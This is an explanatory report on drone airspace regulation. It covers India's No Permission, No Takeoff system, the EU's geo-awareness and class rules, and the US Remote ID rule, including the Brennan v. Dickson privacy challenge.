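On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer reported two drones at Gatwick, London's second airport. The airport closed its runway and, apart from a short reopening in the night, kept it closed until the morning of 21 December because people kept reporting new sightings. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, disrupting travel for about 140,000 people.

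Britain had banned drones within 1 km of an airport's boundary the previous July, so the law already covered such a flight, but the authorities had no way to stop it or find the pilot. Drones in Britain did not yet have to transmit an identity, and a pilot could avoid both DJI's geofence and any warning app by choosing a drone without them. The government soon announced more powers for the police and a larger restricted zone around airports, which took effect in March 2019.

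Nobody has proved that there were any drones, let alone who flew them. No authenticated photograph or video has emerged. Sussex Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them compensation. Within days, a senior detective said there might never have been a drone, which the government attributed to poor communication. The chief constable accepted that people might have mistaken police drones for the intruder. The force closed its investigation in September 2019 without a suspect. It still considered 109 of the 129 sightings credible, since many came from airport staff and other trained observers.

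Gatwick is therefore weak evidence for any particular technique. Without the aircraft, nobody can say whether its maker had installed a geofence, whether the owner had removed one, or whether someone had built it from parts. A Remote ID signal could have confirmed a sighting and led the police to the pilot, but the absence of a signal would not have ruled out a drone that did not transmit. The closure showed that a report of a drone could shut a major airport for more than a day, which made a system that stopped drones from taking off without permission look more attractive.

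### India's No Permission, No Takeoff

India had already written such a system into its rules. On 27 August 2018 the Ministry of Civil Aviation legalised commercial drone flights under the principle of "No Permission, No Takeoff" (NPNT). TechPP (2018) reported that pilots would need permission for every flight unless their drone weighed under 250 g. The rules came into force on 1 December 2018, less than three weeks before the Gatwick closure. An article in International Airport Review gave India's security environment as one reason for the extra precautions.

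The permission was to come from Digital Sky, an online platform run for the aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA). *Privaros* (2020), a research paper on delivery drones, describes the sequence. The operator registers the drone and marks the intended flight area on a map. If the DGCA's server approves the plan, it issues a small file called a permission artefact, with the DGCA's digital signature. The drone may fly only after its own software validates that signature.

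A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The authority keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to every manufacturer. To sign a permission file m, the server computes a short fingerprint of it, H(m), which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The server then uses the secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature s. The drone receives m and s, computes H(m) and uses the public key to check whether s matches. If the operator has edited the file to extend the flight by an hour, the signature no longer matches and the motors stay off, and nobody can forge a new signature without the secret key.

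The *NPNT Test SOP* (2021), a test procedure for manufacturers, also required the firmware to log take-off, landing, and any moment when the drone left the permitted area or exceeded the permitted time. During such a breach, the firmware had to write at least one entry per second. Testers checked that each log carried a valid signature and contained a hash of the previous log, so deleting a flight's log would leave a detectable gap.

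NPNT combined a take-off lock with a geofence drawn for a single flight. It was much stricter than LAANC, which depended on the pilot choosing to request authorization. Like any geofence, it restricted only drones whose firmware contained the check.

The rules came well before a working system to apply them. Digital Sky opened for registrations in December 2018, and in January 2019 the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Drone Ecosystem Policy Roadmap* recommended keeping NPNT in the next set of rules. But Inc42's *India’s Digital Sky Drones Platform Goes Live For Startups, Drone-Makers* reports that clearances for NPNT-compliant drones opened only on 15 August 2020, almost two years after the announcement. Inc42 also called the NPNT requirement a blow to DJI and Parrot, a French manufacturer. Foreign companies would have had to alter their firmware for one country, and in the meantime people in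 India went on using drones that could not read a permission. In January 2020 the government invited owners to declare drones they held outside the system.

In its response to the draft Drone Rules 2021, the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT argued that NPNT would greatly increase safety and security, but complained that no institution was clearly in charge of Digital Sky. It proposed a dedicated public company to run it, like the ones behind India's digital payments and tax systems.

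### The Drone Rules 2021 and the 2025 bill

The Drone Rules, which the government issued on 25 August 2021, ended the requirement to use NPNT for flight. They allow the government to require NPNT hardware and firmware, a tracking beacon or geofencing through a later notification, which must give owners at least six months to comply. The government does not appear to have issued such a notification for NPNT.

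The ministry published a coloured map to replace it on 24 September 2021. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes the zones. In a green zone, a drone of up to 500 kg needs no permission for the flight. Yellow zones begin at 400 ft above a green zone, at 200 ft between 8 and 12 km from an airport's perimeter, and at ground level between 5 and 8 km from it. In a red zone, the operator needs permission from both the ministry and the zone's owner. Over most of the country, a pilot who stays low therefore no longer needs permission for the flight.

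India replaced universal digital permission with a public map before Digital Sky, the platform built for the permission requirement, was finished. In October 2021, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *National UTM Policy Framework* (2021) described the platform as under development and expected to be fully ready by 26 January 2022. Because India never ran NPNT at full scale, its experience provides little evidence of whether NPNT would have reduced dangerous flights.

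The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *The Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* (2025) could bring NPNT back. It would forbid anyone to make, sell or operate a drone without the safety and security features that the government prescribes. Its definition of a security feature includes software that will "ensure authorized manipulation" of the aircraft, which is broad enough to cover NPNT without naming it. The bill would also ban tampering with these features, much as Feinstein had proposed in the United States ten years earlier.

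The Ministry of Civil Aviation released the draft bill on 16 September 2025 and gave the public two weeks to comment. Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm, noted that it would give the government broad rule-making powers, introduce stricter penalties and require a certified pilot even for hobby flights. The bill cannot take effect until Parliament passes it and the government sets a date. In November 2025, *India Drone Regulation* (2025), a guide by the law firm Sarin & Co, still treated the 2021 rules as the law in force.

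### What happens when a permission system fails

LAANC went down across the United States in June 2021. DroneDJ's *FAA experiences nationwide LAANC outage* (2021) reported that the FAA sent pilots to DroneZone, its own web portal, in the meantime. Under the current performance rules, authorisations issued before an outage stay valid, but a new request does not count until the FAA's system has acknowledged it. Pilots who obey the law may therefore have to cancel jobs during an outage, although their drones would still fly without authorisation.

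Under NPNT, the same outage would ground every compliant drone that did not already have a permission. A drone that already had one could still take off, even without a phone signal, because it needs only the public key in its firmware to check the permission's signature. Operators could collect permissions days ahead for planned flights, but not when called out at short notice. Drones without NPNT would be unaffected.

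Errors in the data also have different effects. If a facility map shows too low a ceiling, a Part 107 pilot can ask the tower for permission to fly higher. If it shows too high a ceiling, LAANC may approve a dangerous flight, but controllers can withdraw the authorisation. The FAA's *Section 9. Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability* requires the pilot to acknowledge the withdrawal, and controllers may telephone a pilot who does not respond. A company's software can also introduce mistakes. The FAA admits that before 2023 it knew little about how the apps performed between formal tests and learned of problems largely from the companies, but it now runs spot checks.

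A signature proves that the authority issued the permission and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the map behind it was correct, so the drone would still accept a mistaken approval. A mistaken refusal would be worse for the operator than under LAANC, because nobody on the spot could overrule it. Withdrawing a permission after take-off would require a live connection to the drone or a call to its pilot.

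Emergency crews are the hardest case for either design. In the United States, firefighters, search teams and others can request fast approval to enter temporarily restricted airspace. A LAANC company that offers this service must send the FAA the form at least 15 minutes before the crew needs access, or at least 30 minutes before from midnight to 6 am Eastern Time. If the crew needs access in less than an hour, it must also call a phone line that the FAA staffs around the clock. A person decides whether to approve the request, and no software has to unlock the drone.

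Under NPNT, a fire brigade's drone would need either a signed permission or firmware that exempted it. India faced a similar problem in May 2020, when the ministry opened a separate portal, GARUD, to give public bodies quick exemptions for drone work during the pandemic. The 2025 bill would exclude the armed forces and the central armed police, but fire brigades and state police would depend on exemptions that the government may grant. An emergency override in the firmware would be faster than any portal, but it could be misused in the way the FAA feared in 2016.

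## Europe writes warnings into product law, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, the European Union decided that most new ready-made drones of 250 g or more would have to warn their pilots about restricted airspace, but the pilots would still decide whether to fly. This was milder than the rule in India, which was trying to keep drones grounded until they had a signed permission. The Commission split the EU rule between two regulations. On 12 March it adopted 2019/945, which covers the drone as a product, and on 24 May it adopted 2019/947, which covers the flight. The flight rules have applied since 31 December 2020.

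### One regulation for the product, one for the flight

Aviation authorities normally approve an aircraft's design before anyone may fly it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) exempts low-risk drones from this approval and regulates them much like other consumer goods. The manufacturer must show that a model meets EU requirements, declare this in writing and put the CE mark on the drone. For the lightest drones (C0) and simple model aircraft (C4), the manufacturer may assess the model itself if it follows official European standards. For C1, C2 and C3 drones, an independent testing body must examine the design or approve the manufacturer's quality system.

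Importers must check that the manufacturer has done all this, and shops must check that the drone has the required marks and documents. An importer or shop that alters a drone in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer that learns that a drone does not comply must correct the fault, or withdraw or recall the drone.

The regulation also limits software updates after the sale, allowing them only if the drone still complies. A manufacturer may therefore remove a geofence by update, as DJI began to do in Europe in 2024, but must keep any warning that the drone's class requires.

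A member state may not block the sale of a compliant drone on grounds that the product regulation already covers. A government therefore probably could not require geofencing in drones sold in its country, but the flight regulation lets it set conditions for entering particular areas. The flight regulation also sets out the duties of operators and pilots.

### Class marks and the open category

The open category has three subcategories, which differ mainly in how close a drone may come to people not involved in the flight. A C0 drone may fly over them, but never over a crowd. A C1 pilot may fly only where they expect not to pass over anyone, and must move away quickly if they do. A C2 drone must normally stay 30 metres away, or 5 metres in a slow-flight mode. C3 and C4 drones must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

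EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* gives the current requirements for each class:

| Class | Main limit | Geo-awareness | Direct Remote ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | No | No |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules in an impact with a head | Yes | Yes |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | Yes | Yes |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | Yes | Yes, unless tethered |
| C4 | Under 25 kg, with almost no automatic control | No | No |

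*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) added two classes, C5 and C6, for certain flights outside the open category. An operator may begin these flights after declaring that they fit a standard scenario. Both classes involve Remote ID, according to EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*, but the European standard for geo-awareness covers only C1 to C3.

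Beginners with C0 drones get the least help under the law. The software does not have to warn them about restricted airspace, and they only have to know the manufacturer's instructions, which come with a leaflet on the rules. Pilots of C1 drones must also score at least 75 per cent on a 40-question online exam that includes questions on airspace restrictions.

Many older drones have no warning either. The European Commission lets owners keep flying unmarked models that were on the market before 1 January 2024, with no end date. Owners must fly those weighing 250 g or more far from people, under the same distance rules as C3 drones. The warning requirement will therefore take full effect only once owners have replaced their older drones.

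Neither function has to prevent takeoff, even on a new C1 drone. The owner enters an operator registration number into the Remote ID system, which checks it for errors. If the check fails, the drone must show an error message and may leave the number out of its broadcast, but the law does not require it to block takeoff. The EU did not take up the idea of requiring this until 2026.

The rule against tampering has also weakened. An earlier text published by the Council of the European Union required manufacturers to ensure that the user "cannot modify" the serial number or the positions in the broadcast. The current annex requires a system that "reduces the ability of tampering".

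### The warning, step by step

Geo-awareness must load zone data intact, alert the pilot to a likely breach, and warn the pilot when poor positioning makes the function unreliable. The details are in EN 4709-003, *Aerospace series* (2026), a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN approved it only in January 2026, more than five years after the flight rules took effect. Manufacturers don't have to use it, but it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

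The drone's system first loads the zones. To test this, the manufacturer downloads a file of sample zones from EASA's website, loads it and compares the result with the original. The samples must cover every kind of entry the format allows, because a program that misreads one unit of height could misplace the top of a zone. Where zones overlap, the software must apply the strictest restriction.

The software then compares the drone's position with the boundaries, heights and times in the data. Each zone specifies whether its height limits are measured from sea level or from the ground. Many drones cannot measure their height above the ground, so the standard lets them use height above the take-off point instead, if the manual explains the difference.

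The alert may be a sound, a light, a message, a mark on the map or a vibration in the hand controller. The manufacturer decides how early to give it but must include a safety margin. In the tests, the pilot waits at least three seconds before responding, which allows time to notice the alert and decide what to do.

In those three seconds, before the pilot reacts, a C1 drone at its maximum speed of 19 metres per second covers 57 metres. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 19² / (2 × 5) ≈ 36 metres, and a position error of 5 metres brings the total to 98 metres. A geofence that reacted in half a second would need only about 51 metres. The drone must therefore warn the pilot almost twice as far from the boundary as such a geofence would need to act, and the warning works only if the pilot responds.

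The test flights approach the boundary both head-on and at an angle of less than 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the same drone approaches the boundary at 1.7 metres per second. Software that always alerted the pilot at 98 metres would do so nearly a minute early, and pilots who hear many such alarms may learn to ignore them. Software that also calculates the time to the boundary can avoid these early alarms.

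Finally, the software must warn the pilot if geo-awareness is degraded or has stopped working. This deals with a weakness of DJI's first geofences, which worked only with a good satellite signal. But the standard states that "No reliability or availability requirements are set" for geo-awareness, so a drone that often loses the function can still pass as long as it warns the pilot each time.

The standard assumes that zone data does not need updating during a flight. If the police close an area ten minutes after take-off, a drone that meets the standard may give no warning.

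### What the EU asks of an optional geofence

No drone class from C0 to C4 has to carry a geofence. If a C1, C2 or C3 drone has one, the geofence must meet conditions that protect flight safety and keep the pilot informed.

CEN sets separate tests for the manoeuvre that keeps the drone out of a zone and for the information the pilot receives. The test for the manoeuvre is largely the general requirement that the pilot can control the drone safely. A sudden stop that destabilised the drone would be a defect even if it kept the drone out of the zone.

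A drone with a geofence must still give the warning. If the user can switch the geofence off, the manufacturer must test the warning with the geofence on and off. The EU therefore accepts a geofence that the user can disable, whereas Feinstein's bill in the US Senate would have required safeguards against tampering.

This arrangement avoids one of the FAA's objections to compulsory geofencing, because a pilot with permission to enter a zone can fly on after the warning, although a pilot without permission can too. Manufacturers may decide whether their software handles permissions, and according to the standard, no automatic system for this exists yet. A pilot with permission may therefore get the same alarm as one without it.

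### Each country draws its own zones

Under the flight regulation, member states decide where to create zones, and may do so for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. A state can restrict flights in a zone or relax the rules there, for example by letting drones fly above 120 metres.

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) explain that many bodies may propose a zone, including the police, the military, local councils and nature parks. Places that might need one include hospitals, railways, power lines and artworks. Each state decides who approves the proposals and how accurate the data must be for zones that concern only drones.

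Since 1 January 2022, states have had to publish their zones in "a common unique digital format". EASA's guidance on the format took effect only on 10 February 2022. EASA chose the data model in ED-269, a 2020 standard from EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical standards for aviation. EUROCAE then published a newer model in ED-318, *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024). To avoid confusion, *ED-269 Change 1* (2025) removed the old model from the earlier standard. EASA's July 2024 edition still referred to the old model, so software that must work across Europe may need to read both.

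A common format does not ensure that the data is complete or up to date. The FAA sets a maximum age for each type of data in its approved apps, but the EU's article on zones sets none. If one country publishes a new zone within an hour and its neighbour takes a week, the same drone's warnings will be more reliable on one side of the border than on the other, and the pilot has no easy way to notice. EASA asks neighbouring states to publish the whole of any zone that crosses their border, which helps only if both do so.

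A state may also offer its own map on a website or in an app. EASA asks states to keep these maps consistent with the digital data, since otherwise a pilot could see a restriction on the official map that is missing from the drone's data.

### One zone, from a nature park to the pilot's screen

Suppose a nature park in Latvia wants to protect nesting birds. It sends a proposed boundary and its reasons to the national body that approves zones. That body decides that drones of up to 1.5 kg may fly there, but only below 50 metres, a rule EASA uses as an example.

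The state turns the decision into a digital record of the zone's boundary, its height limits, the point they are measured from and the dates the zone applies. It publishes the record as a file and lists the file's location in its official handbook for pilots. A data service passes the file on, and the operator loads it into the drone's system before the flight. On a map in the style of Latvia's air traffic service, which EASA reproduces, the park appears in yellow because flight there is subject to conditions, whereas red would mean a ban. The pilot can select the zone to read the conditions.

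The software may still apply the rule incorrectly, because the standard requires it to process only boundaries, heights and times, not the drone's weight. If the record marks all the air above the park as restricted, an 800 g drone flying lawfully at 30 metres may set off the alarm. If the record marks only the air above 50 metres, a 2 kg drone flying unlawfully at 30 metres may fail to set it off.

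Measuring height from the take-off point can cause another error. A drone launched from a hill 20 metres above the rest of the park will show 45 metres when it is 65 metres above the lower ground, so it can break the 50-metre limit without warning. Even if the file is correct, the pilot still needs to read the conditions and look at the terrain.

### A pilot who can take over

Warnings depend on a pilot who can act on them, and the open category requires one. EASA's guidance states that "Autonomous operations are not allowed in the 'open' category". The regulation is less direct. It requires the pilot to "have the ability to maintain control of the unmanned aircraft", except when the radio link fails or the aircraft is a free-flight model, which has no external control.

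Automatic flight along a planned route remains legal in most classes, but EASA expects each pilot to fly only one drone at a time. The rules for C4, however, ban nearly all automatic control. A C4 aircraft may have stabilisation that does not directly affect its path, and its controls may move to a preset fixed position if the link fails. The Commission created this class for traditional model aircraft, which it considered to have a good safety record, and wanted to spare them heavy technical requirements.

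Operators cannot fly drones autonomously in the open category. EASA allows autonomous flight in the "specific" category, where the checks can be more or less thorough depending on the flight, and in the "certified" category, which covers the riskiest flights.

The exception for a lost link shows a limit of the warning. C1 drones, and C2 and C3 drones without a tether, must have a reliable way to recover the link or to end the flight with less danger to others. Many fly home automatically when the link is lost. If the route home crosses a restricted zone, the pilot cannot steer the drone around it and may not receive the alert. Only software that automatically keeps the drone out of the zone could help then, and the EU leaves such software optional.

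## The United States chooses broadcast identification, 2019 to 2024

The European Union required most new drones of 250 g or more both to warn their pilots and to identify themselves, while the United States required only identification. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones from a distance, and in 2018 it replaced section 336, a change that allowed the agency to apply such rules to hobbyists too. People still disagreed about how drones should send the information. The FAA first wanted them to report over the internet, but a year later it decided that local radio was enough.

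### The proposal of December 2019

The proposal, published on 31 December 2019, described two kinds of compliant drone (FAA, 2019). A "standard" drone would broadcast by radio and, if the internet was available at take-off, also report to a private company under contract with the agency. A "limited" drone would report only over the internet and could fly no more than 400 ft (122 metres) from its control station. The companies, which the FAA modelled on its LAANC suppliers, would have kept the data for six months.

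Geofencing had a small part in this plan. The manufacturer would have had to build the 400 ft limit into every limited drone, and the FAA named geofencing and a weaker radio link as two ways to do it. The fence would have been centred on the control station instead of an airport, so it would have kept the drone near its pilot but would not have stopped a pilot beside a runway from taking off.

Older and amateur-built drones without Remote ID could have flown only at approved sites run by recognised flying organisations. To count as an amateur builder, a person would have had to make and assemble at least half of the aircraft. Hobbyists would have had to register each aircraft separately instead of using one number for all of them.

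Airlines, private pilots' groups and the Academy of Model Aeronautics asked for more time to respond. The FAA refused to extend the comment period beyond 2 March 2020, according to FreightWaves' *FAA denies requests to extend drone remote ID comment period*. It still received about 53,000 comments.

### Hobbyists, privacy groups and industry object

The final rule, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), summarises the objections and answers them. Many hobbyists worried about the aircraft they already owned. The First Person View Freedom Coalition, whose members fly by watching video from the drone, predicted that the proposal would make drone racing illegal. Traditional model aeroplanes often have no satellite receiver, so their owners would have had to add both a receiver and a transmitter, and the extra weight would have shortened flights. The Academy of Model Aeronautics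 reported that its members owned an average of at least nine aircraft each.

Many commenters argued that only law-abiding flyers would comply. The FAA conceded that a malicious person could build a drone without Remote ID, but replied that the missing signal would help the police decide how to respond. This help is limited, because someone must first notice the drone by other means, and a drone that broadcasts nothing may be legal, for instance if it weighs 249 g and its pilot is flying for fun.

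Privacy advocates disagreed about which method was worse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed requiring an internet connection for take-off because it saw too little benefit for the cost and the loss of privacy, and it thought broadcasting was sufficient. Many pilots, however, objected to broadcasting their own position to everyone nearby. Some described assaults and threats, including threats with firearms. They asked the FAA to encrypt the control station's position so that only the authorities could read it, and pointed out that the agency's own advisory committee had recommended giving the public only the drone's identifier.

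The FAA rejected encryption because drones and receivers might need an internet connection to manage the keys, a requirement that broadcasting avoided, and because a fire crew might need to find a pilot quickly. In response to concerns about threats to pilots, the agency noted that the law already forbids interfering with an aircraft, and suggested that pilots who needed protection could fly from a place with restricted access. A company with a fenced site can do this more easily than a hobbyist in a public park.

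Industry was also divided. AirMap, AT&T and Qualcomm favoured the internet, partly because a network can give the police more information than it gives the public. Amazon and Verizon warned that terrain, interference and limited power would reduce the range of a broadcast. DJI called the limited category virtually useless. Several groups, including AirMap and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, wanted pilots to be able to declare a flight area in an app, much as they did with LAANC. The FAA replied that people in places without an internet connection might not be able to get this information.

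### Why the FAA dropped the internet requirement

The simplest reason was poor mobile service in much of the rural United States. Commenters pointed out that these areas are often the safest places to fly. The proposal had allowed a standard drone to fly without an internet connection as long as it was broadcasting, so many commenters asked why it needed one at all.

A cyberattack on the reporting companies might also have brought down the whole network and grounded large numbers of drones, including those of emergency services. Early in 2020 the FAA brought together prospective suppliers, who raised problems that the agency admits it had not foreseen, including the difficulty of writing technical specifications for drones that nobody had designed yet. The European rules already made broadcasting compulsory and left network reporting optional, so a drone built for Europe might not have been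 legal in the United States.

The FAA published the final rule, which created Part 89 of its regulations, on 15 January 2021. The rule removed the internet requirement, along with the limited category and the 400 ft fence. The agency judged broadcasting sufficient "for the time being" for the flights it then allowed, and left network identification to later rules on traffic management and BVLOS flight. It also barred most drones from using ADS-B, the system by which crewed aircraft transmit their positions, because large numbers of drones could have overloaded the frequencies.

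Dropping the network requirement cut the estimated net cost over ten years from about $582 million to $227 million. The FAA could quantify only $3.6 million in savings, from less time spent on investigations. It described the safety and security benefits but did not estimate their dollar value. In 2016 the agency had refused to require geofencing partly because it could not quantify the benefit. It accepted similar uncertainty with Remote ID, but this time Congress had asked it to act, and security agencies wanted the information.

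Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, objected to the FAA's decision to exclude network Remote ID. It argued that people could follow the broadcasts to learn about customers' deliveries. Aviation Today (2021) reported Wing's view that Americans would not accept such surveillance on the road and "should not accept it in the sky". The FAA did not change its decision.

### Three ways to comply

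Most buyers of a new drone comply by using its built-in Remote ID. The manufacturer must show that the model meets the FAA's requirements, give each drone a standard serial number and file a declaration that the agency accepts. The owner must include the serial number in the registration. Since 16 September 2022, manufacturers have had to build nearly all drones for the American market with built-in Remote ID. The exceptions include drones of 0.55 lb (250 g) or less and home-built ones. A company that sells a complete kit counts as the manufacturer, but a hobbyist who assembles a drone from separately bought parts does not have to meet the production rules. The FAA had dropped the requirement that the hobbyist make half of the aircraft.

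The owner of an older or home-built drone can add a broadcast module, which may be a small separate transmitter or, if the drone already has suitable equipment, a software update. A hobbyist can list several serial numbers under one registration. The module transmits the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. The pilot must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, because the FAA assumes that a pilot who can see the drone has stayed near the take-off point.

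A drone with no Remote ID can fly at an FAA-recognised identification area, usually a model flying club's field. The pilot and drone must stay inside the boundary, and the pilot must be able to see the drone. The final rule let schools and universities, as well as flying organisations, apply for these areas, and removed the proposed deadline for applications. Each approval lasts four years and can be renewed. A pilot whose drone does have Remote ID must still leave it on in these areas.

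These rules apply to drones that owners must register, so a 249 g drone is exempt when flown as a hobby but not when flown under Part 107.

### What the drone must transmit

Part 89 sets what the broadcast must contain and how accurate it must be. It must meet the accuracy figures below with 95 per cent probability.

| Information from a drone with built-in Remote ID | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
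| Serial number or session ID | Not applicable |
| Drone's latitude and longitude | Within 100 ft (30 m) |
| Drone's altitude | Within 150 ft (46 m) |
| Drone's velocity | No figure |
| Control station's latitude and longitude | Within 100 ft (30 m) |
| Control station's altitude | Within 15 ft (4.6 m) |
| Time of the position | No figure, but synchronised with the other data |
| Emergency status | Not applicable |

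The control station's altitude has the tightest limit because the police may need to know whether the pilot is on the street or on a roof. A session ID is a temporary identifier that the FAA can trace to the serial number but the public cannot. Under the proposal, the reporting companies would have issued session IDs, so when the FAA dropped the companies it had to plan another method. The ACLU doubted the value of session IDs for individuals, because the government could still trace them, and thought they would mainly help companies avoid public scrutiny.

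A broadcast module transmits less information than a drone with built-in remote identification. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the required elements in *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*: the module's serial number, the position and altitude of the drone and of its take-off point, the drone's velocity, and the time. A module does not have to report an emergency, because it may not be connected to the drone's other systems.

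The drone or module must transmit at least once a second, and the position it sends may be no more than one second old. A drone flying at 10 metres per second may move 10 metres before the broadcast and another 10 before the next one. With the permitted position error of 30 metres, the drone can be about 50 metres from the latest point on an officer's screen. The officer can still tell which drone is over a stadium, but may not be able to tell which side of a fence it is on.

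### One message, decoded

The FAA requires an open radio format that ordinary phones can receive, but it did not write one itself. Manufacturers generally use F3411, from the standards body ASTM International. A companion document, F3586-22, explains how to use F3411 to meet Part 89, and ASTM describes it as guidance on building, testing and documenting compliant systems. The FAA accepted F3586-22 in August 2022.

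F3411 splits the information into messages of 25 bytes, which the drone sends by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. One type of message carries the serial number, another the drone's position and movement, and a third the control station's position. Suppose that a phone near a field in Kansas receives a message whose first byte is 12 in hexadecimal notation. The 1 means that this is a position message, and the 2 gives the version of the format. The main fields that follow might contain these values:

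| Field | Stored value | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 2 | Code | Airborne |
| Direction | 90 | Degrees clockwise from north | Flying east |
| Speed | 40 | × 0.25 | 10 m/s |
| Vertical speed | 2 | × 0.5 | Climbing at 1 m/s |
| Latitude | 390,500,000 | ÷ 10,000,000 | 39.05° north |
| Longitude | −957,000,000 | ÷ 10,000,000 | 95.70° west |
| Altitude | 2,660 | × 0.5, then − 1,000 | 330 m |
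| Time | 18,005 | ÷ 10 | 1,800.5 seconds after the hour |

The format multiplies and shifts the values so it can send them as whole numbers, which take up less space than decimals. The time in this message is half a second past the half-hour.

A single message is weak proof that a pilot flew above the 400 ft (122 metre) limit. The broadcast altitude is measured from a standard mathematical model of the Earth's shape, not from the ground. If a drone broadcasts an altitude of 330 metres over a field that lies at 250 metres on the same scale, it is only 80 metres up. The permitted error of 46 metres means that its true height could be anywhere from 34 to 126 metres, and the top of that range is just over the limit.

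Broadcasting the control station's position makes the pilot much easier to find. If a drone at 39.050° north and 95.700° west broadcasts a control station position of 39.049° north and 95.701° west, the pilot is about 111 metres south and 86 metres west of the drone. The distance is √(111² + 86²), or about 140 metres, which an officer can walk in two minutes.

None of these messages contains a name or address. Part 89 does not require a digital signature, so a forged message can look the same as a genuine one.

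### The take-off condition

Under section 89.310, a drone with built-in Remote ID must test its Remote ID equipment before each flight and report the result to the pilot. The drone "must not be able to take off" if the equipment is not working, and a separate clause applies the same ban if it is not broadcasting the required information. EU law, by contrast, lets a drone take off without a valid operator number in its broadcast.

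The lock is much narrower than the one India had planned. It checks that the transmitter works, but not whether the owner has registered or the flight is legal. An unregistered pilot with a working drone can still take off beside an airport, although the broadcast will show where the pilot is standing. A module does not have to lock the drone, but it must warn the pilot of a fault, and the pilot is then responsible for keeping the drone on the ground.

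If the broadcast equipment fails in flight, the FAA requires the pilot to land "as soon as practicable", which leaves time to choose a safe spot. The software does not have to bring the drone down. Some commenters had feared that a fault would cut the power in flight. The FAA refused to add an exception for emergency services, but it can authorise them case by case.

The condition can prevent some lawful flights. Indoor flights do not need Remote ID, because the FAA does not regulate flight inside buildings. But a drone that cannot determine its position indoors may be unable to complete its broadcast, and the FAA warned that some designs might then not fly. A company that inspects warehouses would have to check this before buying a drone. The agency did not expect the loss of satellite signals during an outdoor flight to count as an equipment failure.

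### Who can read the signal and who can name the owner

Anyone within range who has a suitable phone and app can read the broadcast, including the police, other pilots, neighbours and people hostile to drones.

According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), only the agency and law enforcement can connect the serial number to a registered owner. In 2022, the rule gave the police no direct access to the register. An officer could read the broadcast like anyone else, but had to go through the FAA to get the owner's name. That name might not be the pilot's, since owners lend their drones. An officer close enough to walk to the control station may therefore learn more from the broadcast than from the register.

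### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot, owned RaceDayQuads, a shop for racing drones and parts. He and the shop sued on 12 March 2021, according to a law review comment on the case, *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023). Their main argument relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. A search in this sense happens when the government intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to keep private.

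Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security concerns, but he objected to what he saw as constant tracking without a warrant. He cited Supreme Court cases in which the government collected 127 days of phone location data and tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. He also argued that the rule reached into the home, where the law protects privacy most strongly, because a pilot might fly low in a fenced back garden or control the drone from indoors.

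The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge on 29 July 2022. Writing for the court in *Brennan v. Dickson*, Pillard (2022) explained that Brennan wanted the whole rule struck down, so he had to show that it was unconstitutional in every situation. Most drones fly in the open where anyone can see them, so their pilots cannot reasonably expect the location to be private.

Long-term tracking can violate the Fourth Amendment even in public places, but Pillard found that the rule did not authorise it. The rule required owners to have a transmitter but did not direct the police to monitor it. The flights are also short. An FAA survey found that hobbyists averaged seven flights a month, totalling about 94 minutes, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the month. The signal reached about a mile by Brennan's own estimate, and the broadcast did not name anyone.

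The FAA's change of plan in 2021 helped its defense. Under the original proposal, companies would have collected reports from across the country and stored them for six months. Those records would have been much more like the phone records in the case Brennan cited. Pillard noted that the final rule had dropped this system and that the agency had no plans to log the broadcasts.

The court also dismissed several procedural complaints, including one about the FAA's private discussions with the industry group in early 2020. It found that the discussions had not materially affected the rule.

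Under the decision, a pilot may still challenge a particular use of Remote ID, either before it happens, if the threat is specific enough, or in an enforcement case. Pillard accepted that government collection of drone data might one day violate a pilot's privacy. The court did not decide whether the FAA could rely on an exception to the warrant requirement if Remote ID was a search.

Much of the reasoning depends on how the authorities use the broadcasts. If a city installed receivers on its rooftops and stored every broadcast for years, the short range of each signal would protect pilots far less. Someone who could prove this had happened to them would have a stronger case than Brennan, who could only predict it.

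### Enforcement begins before the police are ready

Pilots were supposed to comply from 16 September 2023, but many owners had been unable to find an add-on module. On 15 September, the FAA announced that it might not act against violations before 16 March 2024. It promised "discretion" but did not formally change the deadline, according to the statement quoted by Rupprecht Law, whose founder had argued Brennan's case. The FAA ended this discretion in March 2024, more than four years after it had published the proposal.

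A broadcast is of little use to police who do not know it exists. One commenter had warned the FAA about this, pointing to the cost of equipping 18,000 police departments and training 750,000 officers. The agency recognised the cost but answered that the rule placed no requirements on local police and that it expected them to spend what they needed.

*Drones* (2024), a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had few resources to help them. It was building an interface that would give police registration details, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was building an app that would connect to it, but neither agency had a plan or timeline for releasing its part.

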